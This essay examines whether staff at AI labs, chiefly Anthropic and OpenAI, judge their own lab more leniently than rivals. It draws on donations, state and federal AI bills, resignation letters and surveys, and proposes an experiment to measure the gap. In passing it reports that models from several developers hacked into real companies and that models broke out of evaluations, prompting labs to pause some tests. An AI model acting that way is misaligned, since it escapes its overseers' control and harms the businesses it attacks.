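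Anthropic also argued that its preferred policies weren't for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is a relevant difference from paying for looser rules, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was disinterested, since a rule can burden a company's competitors more than the company itself.

People also disagree about whether Brockman's donation counts as an action by OpenAI. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) called Leading the Future OpenAI-backed. In June OpenAI responded to such descriptions by saying that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". An Anthropic employee who still holds OpenAI responsible for Brockman's donation should also hold Anthropic responsible for its founders' personal donations.

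One of those founders, Tom Brown, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. This is the closest anyone at Anthropic has come to the donation that Amodei called "evil", a separate $25 million from the Brockmans to the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc., though Brown gave a hundredth as much. Amodei could consistently tolerate Brown's donation if he objected to the size of the Brockmans' donation or to Trump himself, but not if he objected to AI executives courting the party in power, because Shultz links Brown's donation to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. Amodei doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Brown's donation.

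Some OpenAI staff criticised their president's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to Stan. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the company's later statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group.

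Others gave money to the opposing side. Some OpenAI employees promised in July to give a combined $200,000-plus to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that competes with Leading the Future, Stan reported. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, according to Inc. (2026). *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees supported Bores, whom Brockman wanted defeated, while Anthropic employees' donations matched their chief executive's politics.

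These employees spent their own money opposing a cause their company's president had funded, apparently putting their views on regulation first. This is some of the best evidence that lab staff aren't simply loyal to their employer. Anthropic's donors may also have put their views first, but their company was on the same side, so their donations can't show whether the cause or the company mattered more to them.

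The donors may not be typical of OpenAI's staff. Employees who were angry about Brockman's donation had more reason to give than those who didn't mind it, and a few well-paid people could have supplied most of the money. The employees who funded the Guardrails Alliance also can't have objected to super PACs as such. They must have disliked Leading the Future's goals or tactics, so they too were judging a method at least partly by the cause it served.

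### Two California bills

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should regulate such risks instead of the states. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. In a letter that August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

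The next year Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse its successor, SB 53, as KQED reported. The bill, which later became law, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both objected to parts of the original SB 1047, and an OpenAI employee could fairly point out that Anthropic helped to weaken it. But Anthropic then cautiously supported the weaker version, and OpenAI didn't. Someone who thinks the bill was worth passing therefore has a good reason to judge the labs differently. Someone who thinks it would have done more harm than good should prefer OpenAI's position.

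In his December post, Amodei writes that in 2024 he spent many hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047, drafting alternative versions himself and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He was convinced that Newsom would veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. By his account, Anthropic also wanted a stronger SB 53, but the bill's author had to compromise to win another large company's neutrality.

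He says Anthropic was moderate because of political circumstances, and that other companies opposed the bill because they disliked it so much. This may be accurate, but he could be accused of group-serving attribution if he refused to accept political realism as an excuse when OpenAI asked for a weaker bill.

### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department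 would need a federal court order to block a model, and that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's draft much weaker in two respects. First, evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least demanding audits. Second, the draft made it hard to block a model, because the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving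 a dangerous model available.

Hashim thought parts of Anthropic's draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. He also found that the two bills overrode state laws in mostly the same way, the main difference being that Anthropic's would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A critic who attacked Anthropic's preemption clause but accepted the FRONTIER Act's would have to justify this by that difference. Bullock, at least, had not criticized only Anthropic. In July, Bullock (2026) had argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that an earlier federal proposal was harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

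Critics of the draft's danger threshold face a similar question, because Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to help define the risks that a company must plan for and report on, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and reporting may be too high for emergency action.

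### How Anthropic defended it

Anthropic at first defended the draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

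Cimino defended the need for a court order by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that under workplace safety law a judge can order an immediate halt before the company is told.

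Amodei later made a more interesting argument for involving courts. He wrote that an agency that can block models at will may never develop a rigorous process and end up approving more than it should, whereas an agency that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter. This could be right, and it is a reason not to assume the provision was self-serving. But it only supports making Commerce explain its decisions. It doesn't justify requiring the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

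Amodei has also replied directly to Calvin, who had listed nine things Anthropic had done, including the draft bill, that made him doubt its commitment to safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei praised Calvin's scrutiny and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also gave his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and its strong safeguards against biological weapons, and argued that these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's examples.

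A good record makes it more likely that a bad clause was an honest mistake, but it doesn't improve the clause. People at OpenAI could also cite a good record of their own, perhaps starting with the losses they published in November. An Anthropic employee who accepts Amodei's defence should be willing to consider OpenAI's overall record when OpenAI makes a mistake.

In December Amodei went further, writing that Anthropic shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that he hadn't read it himself because it was a quick effort and not a serious push to pass a law, and he took responsibility for these errors. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's original statement, although a company can believe in a set of policies and still consider the wording unfinished.

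Early in 2026, Amodei had told his staff that OpenAI's messaging showed "who they really are", but he now attributed Anthropic's mistake to haste. The contrast only suggests group-serving attribution, because the two acts were so different.

### Similar proposals from other people

It would suggest a double standard if Anthropic staff had condemned such provisions when rivals supported them. The nearest example is a June 2025 article in which Amodei opposed a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and objecting that it would prevent states from acting while providing no national strategy. He also called the motives behind it understandable, which is more generous than some of his comments about OpenAI.

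The proposed ten-year freeze came from politicians, not a competing lab, and offered no federal safety rules in return. Anthropic's draft included some federal safety rules and left several kinds of state law alone. Amodei could therefore oppose the freeze and support a narrower trade without contradicting himself. Anthropic staff don't appear to have publicly attacked a rival lab for proposing a clause like the one in Anthropic's draft, so the leak doesn't establish a double standard.

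This case is better evidence of hypocrisy. In February Anthropic had said that Public First Action would oppose overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", and Cimino said the company had held a similar position since 2024. If Hashim is right that the draft would arguably have made dangerous models harder to block than they are now, it did not meet Anthropic's own condition.

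Anthropic had also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has promoted bills stronger than SB 53. Yet the federal draft would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation. Cimino said the revised version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators.

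Anthropic employees can test themselves for a double standard by imagining that Politico had found the same draft circulating under OpenAI's name. If they would have called OpenAI's draft an attempt to escape state regulation, they have no good reason to call Anthropic's a hurried mistake. Anthropic's support for SB 53 makes haste a likelier explanation, but it doesn't rule out self-interest.

### Legal demands on critics

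Calvin had clashed with OpenAI a year before he criticised Anthropic's bill. In October 2025 he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents, including his private messages about SB 53. Other nonprofit critics of the company reported similar demands. OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

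Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly sided with the critics. He wrote that what his company was doing didn't seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He criticized the company against his own interests, when he could have excused its act by pointing to the lawsuit.

His post shows that staff don't always defend their own lab. We can't tell from it whether he judges all labs alike, because no other lab is known to have sent its nonprofit critics comparable demands. Amodei's courteous reply to Calvin isn't a comparable case, since Encode had not intervened in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Anthropic staff should allow for that difference when they compare the two responses. However, the lawsuit does less to justify the demand for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's case.

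Achiam argued that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity was a duty that held the company to a higher standard, and that it should not become a power people feared. His reasoning also differs from that of people who excuse a method because they like its cause. An employee who reasoned that way could have argued from the same mission that OpenAI was entitled to defend itself aggressively because its work was so important.

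## What current and former lab employees report

While Joshua Achiam criticised a specific act, OpenAI's subpoenas, other lab employees have described how their colleagues think about rivals in general. The fullest account is Zarkesh's letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He left about three months before publishing the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

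### From trusting one's own lab to distrusting rivals

Zarkesh begins by defending Anthropic. He believes it was a sincere attempt to put powerful AI in the hands of people who understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He thinks the company still selects altruistic employees and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

In Zarkesh's view, employees who think their lab is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier for them to justify relaxing a safety principle to keep up. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

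He thinks this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

Zarkesh also worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead, and that argument gets weaker if the others turn out to be careful too.

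He believes individual employees have the same incentive. People who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, as he did with work he had been proud of. In the position he describes, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

An employee in that position has a reason to see a rival's safety measure as a tactic, because a sincere measure would weaken the case for her own work. Zarkesh is particularly worried about negotiations over how to slow AI development. Every proposed limit has real flaws, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable argument against it. He thinks the company may struggle to tell whether it objects to the flaws or to losing its lead.

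He suspects that even OpenAI's published losses may serve its interests, so he isn't asking his former colleagues to believe that rivals are selfless. A safety measure can be both sincere and convenient, and the fact that a lab benefits from it doesn't prove that it was only a tactic.

Zarkesh had almost finished the letter when Amodei published his second essay on pacing AI, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). The 4,033-word essay gave OpenAI's disclosure one appreciative sentence. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article, reports that Zarkesh found this very dismissive. To call it a double standard, we would need to know how much credit Amodei expected OpenAI to give Anthropic for a similar step.

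### How Zarkesh changed his mind

Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic deserves "a great deal of credit" for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving researchers to safety work. He praises its alignment research and its work with politicians on regulation. But he thinks it has also sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helping Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

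His account of his own thinking is more revealing than his opinion of the company, because it is first-hand. According to IT之家, he already called Anthropic's culture a kind of hive mind while he worked there, but he didn't realise that its distrust might be turning important potential partners into enemies. OpenAI frightened him because he thought it was careless and didn't take some risks seriously enough. He now believes he was too prejudiced against Altman.

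He says he saw the full extent of his motivated reasoning only after he had left and talked to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He writes that a bias is hard to recognise when intelligent and well-meaning colleagues share it. Students in Cohen's experiments on party labels likewise failed to notice how much their party had influenced them.

Zarkesh may also have changed his mind because the facts changed. He writes that Anthropic's competitors came to share many of its concerns about AI, so a low opinion of OpenAI could have been fair when he joined and unfair two years later. He also accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons for its distrust.

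Alternatively, Zarkesh may have exchanged his colleagues' opinions for those of people outside Anthropic. Having given up a job he was proud of, he has a reason to believe that leaving was right, and IT之家 reports that his conversations with outsiders made him surer of it. Those conversations could have reinforced a bias, just as talking to colleagues could have. Still, he is admitting to a prejudice of his own, which is harder than accusing other people of one.

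His account mainly covers what staff think of rivals' intentions, which isn't enough to show a double standard. An Anthropic researcher who distrusted Altman because of something she had seen him do might be judging everyone by the same standard.

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). No current employee appears to have answered it publicly in the first few days. This silence doesn't show whether his former colleagues agree with him, because a company that has just listed its shares has good reason to discourage its staff from arguing in public.

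### A rival as the yardstick

Ivan Vendrov (2026), who was at Anthropic about three years ago, argues in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that people there will generally do whatever increases the company's power as long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys, or at least not worse than Altman. In his view, they want to look good to themselves, to one another and to thinkers they admire, and the company has made serious sacrifices to do so. He doesn't mean that they are trying to fool the public.

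If he is right, staff who think poorly of a rival hold their own lab to a lower standard. Suppose they rate the rival's conduct at 3 out of 10 and are satisfied as long as their own lab does better. They would then accept conduct they rate at 4 from their own lab, but would not if they had rated the rival at 6. They could make this mistake even if 3 is a fair rating.

Vendrov's essay is more interpretation than eyewitness report. Its subtitle is "an attempt to narrativize", and he imagines a scene in a tent at a Burning Man event where the founders decide to start the company. He also criticizes OpenAI and Google, and finds their talk of benefiting everyone as vague as Anthropic's.

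The safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, so any distrust he had of OpenAI did not stop him from working there. VKTR's *A World in Peril* lists him among several people who had recently left Anthropic in early 2026.

### Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

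Coxon reached the same verdict on Anthropic and OpenAI, though he explained their conduct differently. He wrote in his post that OpenAI lacked seriousness and that Anthropic was determined to get there first, so loyal staff at either lab could still quote his criticism of the other.

Coxon was more specific about Anthropic's attitude to rivals in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. He said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, which can help justify pushing ahead. His remark supports Zarkesh's account and came more than two months before Zarkesh published his letter, but it is a hedged impression from someone who had been at the company for four months.

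Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what competitive pressure would do in future. Zarkesh believes it has already weakened the company's safety policies. They may be talking about different things, since a lab can withdraw a promise to pause without skipping any of its current tests.

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he also said on television that Anthropic wasn't Coxon's main worry, a claim Coxon disavowed.

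Coxon's resignation post gives Amodei some support, because in it Coxon criticised two companies and an industry-wide race. His later statements give Amodei much less. In a question-and-answer session a week after he resigned, Coxon said Anthropic had largely started the latest race towards self-improving AI because its leaders believed the race was inevitable. According to 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic：挑起竞赛 逼得OpenAI砍副业* (2026), he added that Anthropic was pushing so hard that OpenAI had to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora. He thought anyone who believes such a race is inevitable should stay out of it.

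Amodei may have softened criticism of his own company by treating it as criticism of the industry, or he may have remembered the post's general warning better than its details. He would be showing group-serving attribution if he treated a similar resignation from OpenAI as proof of what its leaders are like, but he doesn't appear to have commented on a closely matched case.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has confirmed part of what Coxon and Zarkesh say about the company's reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that he told CNN he still believed the wrong people would end up controlling the technology if Anthropic moved too slowly. Distrust of whoever would otherwise lead is thus part of his own case for speed. The claim that this distrust is excessive still rests on Coxon's and Zarkesh's judgment.

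### Testimony from other labs

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to have published a comparable account of how their colleagues regard rival labs, but this doesn't show that staff at those labs are fairer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do things differently, so former Anthropic employees have an obvious reason to write about how Anthropic staff see OpenAI. Former employees of other labs have mostly written about their own employer's conduct.

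In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about AI's risks. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, said OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few details the group gave. The confidentiality agreements may explain this. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

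Kokotajlo also thanked OpenAI in November 2026 for publishing its losses. Someone who had simply turned against his former employer would more likely have called the publication a stunt.

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Their threat may have reflected both loyalty and financial interest, since Platformer notes that the company's commercial prospects had made their shares worth millions of dollars. The episode doesn't show what those employees thought of Anthropic.

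Less evidence is available from the other labs. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported in September that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic were leaving for independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. Nolan reported that senior researchers at Meta signed the July petition on slowing AI development. No similar criticism from xAI's staff seems to be public.

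### Staff who criticise their own labs

Current employees have also criticised their employers. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. According to Axios, he added that "Anthropic is trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

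Hubinger criticized his lab's progress but judged its intentions generously. This resembles how people tend to explain their own group's failures, but his judgment may also be accurate, since he works with the people he was describing. He would be applying a double standard if he took the same kind of failure at OpenAI as evidence that it wasn't trying its best.

Samuel Marks, who had called xAI reckless over Grok 4 the year before, replied to Coxon that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that models "from multiple developers" had hacked into real companies. Nolan reported that Marks was writing in a personal capacity. Zarkesh and Coxon had described fear of rivals as a motive at Anthropic, while Marks described it as a motive across the industry and did not exempt his own lab.

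Jakub Pachocki's September warning about scaling at maximum speed covered OpenAI as well as its rivals. According to dates Nolan gives, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra nine days earlier, so the warning applied to work already under way. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was similarly frank about the lack of a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he told Axios, adding that OpenAI was not alone in this.

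Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. According to VKTR, he wrote that he had often seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. His complaint is closer to a charge of hypocrisy than of unfairness towards rivals.

This criticism rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which lab staff see no fault in their own company, but it doesn't rule out a double standard. A critic who rates her own lab's launch 3 out of 10 still has an own-lab gap if she rates a rival's matched launch 1. In his post, Hubinger judges only his own lab. Coxon, Marks and Pachocki come closer to a comparison because each applied a general judgment to more than one lab, but none compared two specific matched acts.

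Some employees may also think of researchers at all labs as their in-group. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises Axios's November interviews with more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Staff at both companies accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, and rank-and-file researchers and executives were divided over how fast to go. Some people thought humans could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training.

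Some researchers may trust their counterparts at a rival lab more than their own executives, and asking them only where they work would miss this. But anonymous interviews can't show how common this view is, and people worried about safety have more reason to talk to a reporter.

### What staff surveys asked

A survey could reach employees who don't write open letters. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. AIWI lists four subjects: awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. None of these is about how staff judge other labs.

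The organisers also tell staff in the invitation that they "do not compare or rank companies", so answers that make an employer look better or worse won't help or hurt it. This removes one reason to protect an employer and should encourage honest answers. But respondents don't have to name their company, and answers from those who don't can't be used to compare labs.

In October 2026, a survey by Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes these as safety concerns, but the question also covered capability and accuracy. "AI workers" is also a broader group than frontier lab staff.

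Nearly a quarter of the workers thought their own company overstated what its AI could do, and 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Many people therefore doubt their employer without leaving it, but these findings don't show whether they would be more or less forgiving of a competitor.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Workers' reasons for staying silent could distort the public record in different ways. In the Movchan survey, 40% cited fear of losing shares or the right to receive them, which discourages people from criticising their own lab but not its rivals. Another 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, which should discourage criticism of rivals too, because a rival might be their next employer. If the first fear is stronger, staff will seem more critical of rivals, relative to their own lab, than they really are.

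Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. Half think it is more responsible than its rivals, and half think it is no better. If one in 20 of the first group posts an opinion and one in 100 of the second does, the public will see 25 loyal posts and five sceptical ones. The staff would look strongly biased towards their employer even though they were evenly divided.

Former employees can distort the record in the opposite direction, because people with serious doubts are more likely to resign and explain why. Zarkesh himself says that few people leave Anthropic. The direct testimony about Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI comes mainly from him, Coxon and Vendrov, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if they were a random sample.

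The departing researchers' financial interests don't clearly explain what they said. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he told Axios he still had shares in OpenAI. He stood to gain if people thought better of OpenAI than of Anthropic, yet he said neither was acting responsibly. Other departing researchers, particularly from Google, had stayed for years and presumably kept their shares, which would have given them a continuing financial stake in the company they criticised.

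Employees who stay may keep quiet about rival labs' good decisions as well as their own lab's failures. Someone at Anthropic who admired OpenAI's decision to publish its losses, or someone at OpenAI who admired Anthropic's delay, would risk annoying colleagues by saying so. Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company, with whom they could at least share such opinions.

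## How to test lab staff directly, and what reduces a double standard

Researchers could test whether staff judge their own lab differently from a rival by describing the same act to staff at two labs and randomly choosing which lab to name as responsible. This would give better evidence than letters and interviews do.

### The two-lab experiment

The description might read: "A lab released its most capable model to all paying customers. It had finished its own tests for dangerous capabilities, but it gave outside testers only four days with the model and published the system card three weeks after launch. The lab said a competitor's upcoming launch had affected the release date."

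Half the participants at each lab would read that Lab A had done this, and half that Lab B had. They would then rate how responsible the decision was, from 0 to 10. Each person should see only one version, to avoid the order effect that was possible in Oskamp's study. The average ratings might be:

| Who answered | Act credited to A | Act credited to B | A's rating minus B's | Own-lab gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
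| A's staff | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B's staff | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the researchers had asked only A's staff, they would have found a 2-point gap and no way to interpret it. A's staff might be biased, or A might deserve more trust. B's staff help to separate the two explanations, because a real advantage for A should raise A's ratings at both labs, whereas loyalty should raise A's ratings at one lab and B's at the other. If s is the shared view of how much better A is, and g is the own-lab gap that loyalty or inside knowledge creates, then:

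A's staff: s + g = 2

B's staff: s − g = 0

The average of the two differences is s = 1, so staff at the two labs together rate A higher by 1 point. Subtracting one difference from the other and halving the result gives g = 1, the average own-lab gap.

These equations assume that the staff of both labs favour their own employer equally. If they don't, the experiment still gives the average gap but can't show who is responsible for it. The same ratings would appear if the labs were equally trustworthy and only A's staff were biased, by 2 points, or if A deserved 2 points more and only B's staff were biased. Staff at a third lab could help to distinguish between these explanations if they favoured neither lab.

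The effect of inside knowledge is harder to remove, and it could lead staff to judge their own lab and a rival differently without being unfair. The researchers could reduce this problem by specifying which tests the lab ran and asking participants what else they assumed. They could also include acts that staff can judge with less inside knowledge, such as a donation to a super PAC.

A version that named no lab would show how much of the gap comes from leniency towards the staff's own lab and how much from harshness towards the rival. If A's staff rated the act 6 when A did it, 5.8 when "a frontier lab" did it and 4 when B did it, most of the gap would come from harshness towards B.

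### Asking for a probability as well as a verdict

Two people can agree on how likely it is that a launch was reckless and still disagree about whether to call it reckless. In a review of how people interpret research, MacCoun (1998) gives a simple formula for the probability at which someone should accept a claim:

p* = u(FP) ÷ [u(FN) + u(FP)]

Here u(FP) is how bad the person thinks it would be to accept a false claim, and u(FN) is how bad they think it would be to reject a true one. For an employee judging a launch, the false claim would be an unfair accusation that the launch was reckless.

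A lab employee might think that accusing her own lab unfairly is twice as bad as excusing it wrongly, so she would condemn its launch only if she saw more than a 67% chance that it was reckless. For a rival she might think the reverse, which lowers the threshold to 33%. If she sees a 50% chance that each launch was reckless, she will clear her own lab and condemn the rival. Researchers who collected only her verdicts couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who thought the rival's launch was more likely to be reckless.

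MacCoun argues that different consequences can justify different yes-or-no verdicts but not reading the same evidence as stronger or weaker. The employee would still have to explain why the consequences differ between labs. Damage to her own lab's reputation wouldn't count as a difference, because an unfair accusation damages a rival's reputation too.

### Real acts and invented ones

Researchers who test lab staff by crediting one lab's decision to another might do better with obscure decisions. They can't credit OpenAI with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, because everyone in the industry knows it was Anthropic's model. MacCoun describes a study by Peters and Ceci, who retyped 12 published scientific papers, gave them invented authors and institutions, and sent them back to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The editors recognised only three. Lab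 staff might also fail to recognise an old response to a government consultation or a minor change to a safety framework.

Invented acts are easier to control, but they lack the detail that makes real decisions hard to judge. Participants may also reject a story that doesn't fit what they know of the lab, or guess what the study is about. The researchers would have to tell them afterwards that the act never happened.

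A compromise is to use actions that both labs have taken, as Bernstein and colleagues did with Presidents Obama and Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some evaluations in 2026 after their models broke out of tests, so a short description could truthfully name either company. It would have to leave out details that differ, such as the size of the breach, and participants who remembered those details might still factor them into their judgments.

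Researchers could also test whether staff judge a lapse more leniently when they know it happened than when they imagine it. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told one group of people a fact relevant to a political belief and asked what they believed. They asked another group what they would believe if the fact were true. In a version for AI labs, some of OpenAI's staff would learn that the company had published a safety report late and say what they thought of it, and others would say what they would think if it had. Anthropic's staff would judge the same lapse in the same two ways. If knowing the lapse was real made OpenAI's staff more forgiving but not Anthropic's, OpenAI's staff would seem to have relaxed their standard to fit what their company had done.

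### How many people it would take

A rough rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the gap in standard deviations, and n is the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of 0.4 requires about 100 people per group, and detecting a gap of 0.2 requires about 400. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, those gaps are 0.8 and 0.4 points out of 10.

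The two-lab experiment compares everyone who read their own lab's name with everyone who read the rival's. Each lab supplies half of each group, so it must provide about 100 participants to detect the larger gap and 400 to detect the smaller one. Measuring one lab's gap separately would take twice as many people from that lab.

If one employee in ten agreed to take part, the researchers would have to invite 1,000 people at each lab to detect a gap of 0.4, and 4,000 to detect a gap of 0.2. The smaller labs may not have that many staff. More than 1,200 employees across the leading labs signed the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development, so finding a few hundred volunteers seems realistic. But volunteers may differ from their colleagues. If the study recruited mainly people worried about safety, it could miss the most loyal staff.

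Asking each person about several different acts would help, because 80 people who rated ten acts each would supply as many ratings as 800 people who rated one. But if some employees were much more biased than others, the 80 would give a less reliable estimate of bias among staff in general. They might also guess the purpose of the study after seeing a few lab names.

For a longer list of decisions, researchers could use the item response model that Reimer and colleagues used for protests. It can convert a difference in permissiveness into a number of decisions, which is easier to understand. For example, researchers might find that a typical employee accepts 14 of 25 decisions when her own lab makes them and 11 when a rival does.

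### Fixing the criteria first

No published trial appears to show that any remedy for double standards works at an AI lab. The evidence for such remedies comes mostly from students and online volunteers making hypothetical decisions, as Axt and To (2024) acknowledge in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to make judgments fairer.

The most promising remedy for group bias is to choose the criteria before knowing whom they will favour. Axt and To describe an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) in which participants chose a police chief. Some participants saw a streetwise man and a well-educated woman, and others saw the reverse. Participants tended to prefer the man in both cases, so they can't have been applying a fixed idea of what the job required. When participants had to decide which quality mattered more before seeing the candidates,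 the bias disappeared.

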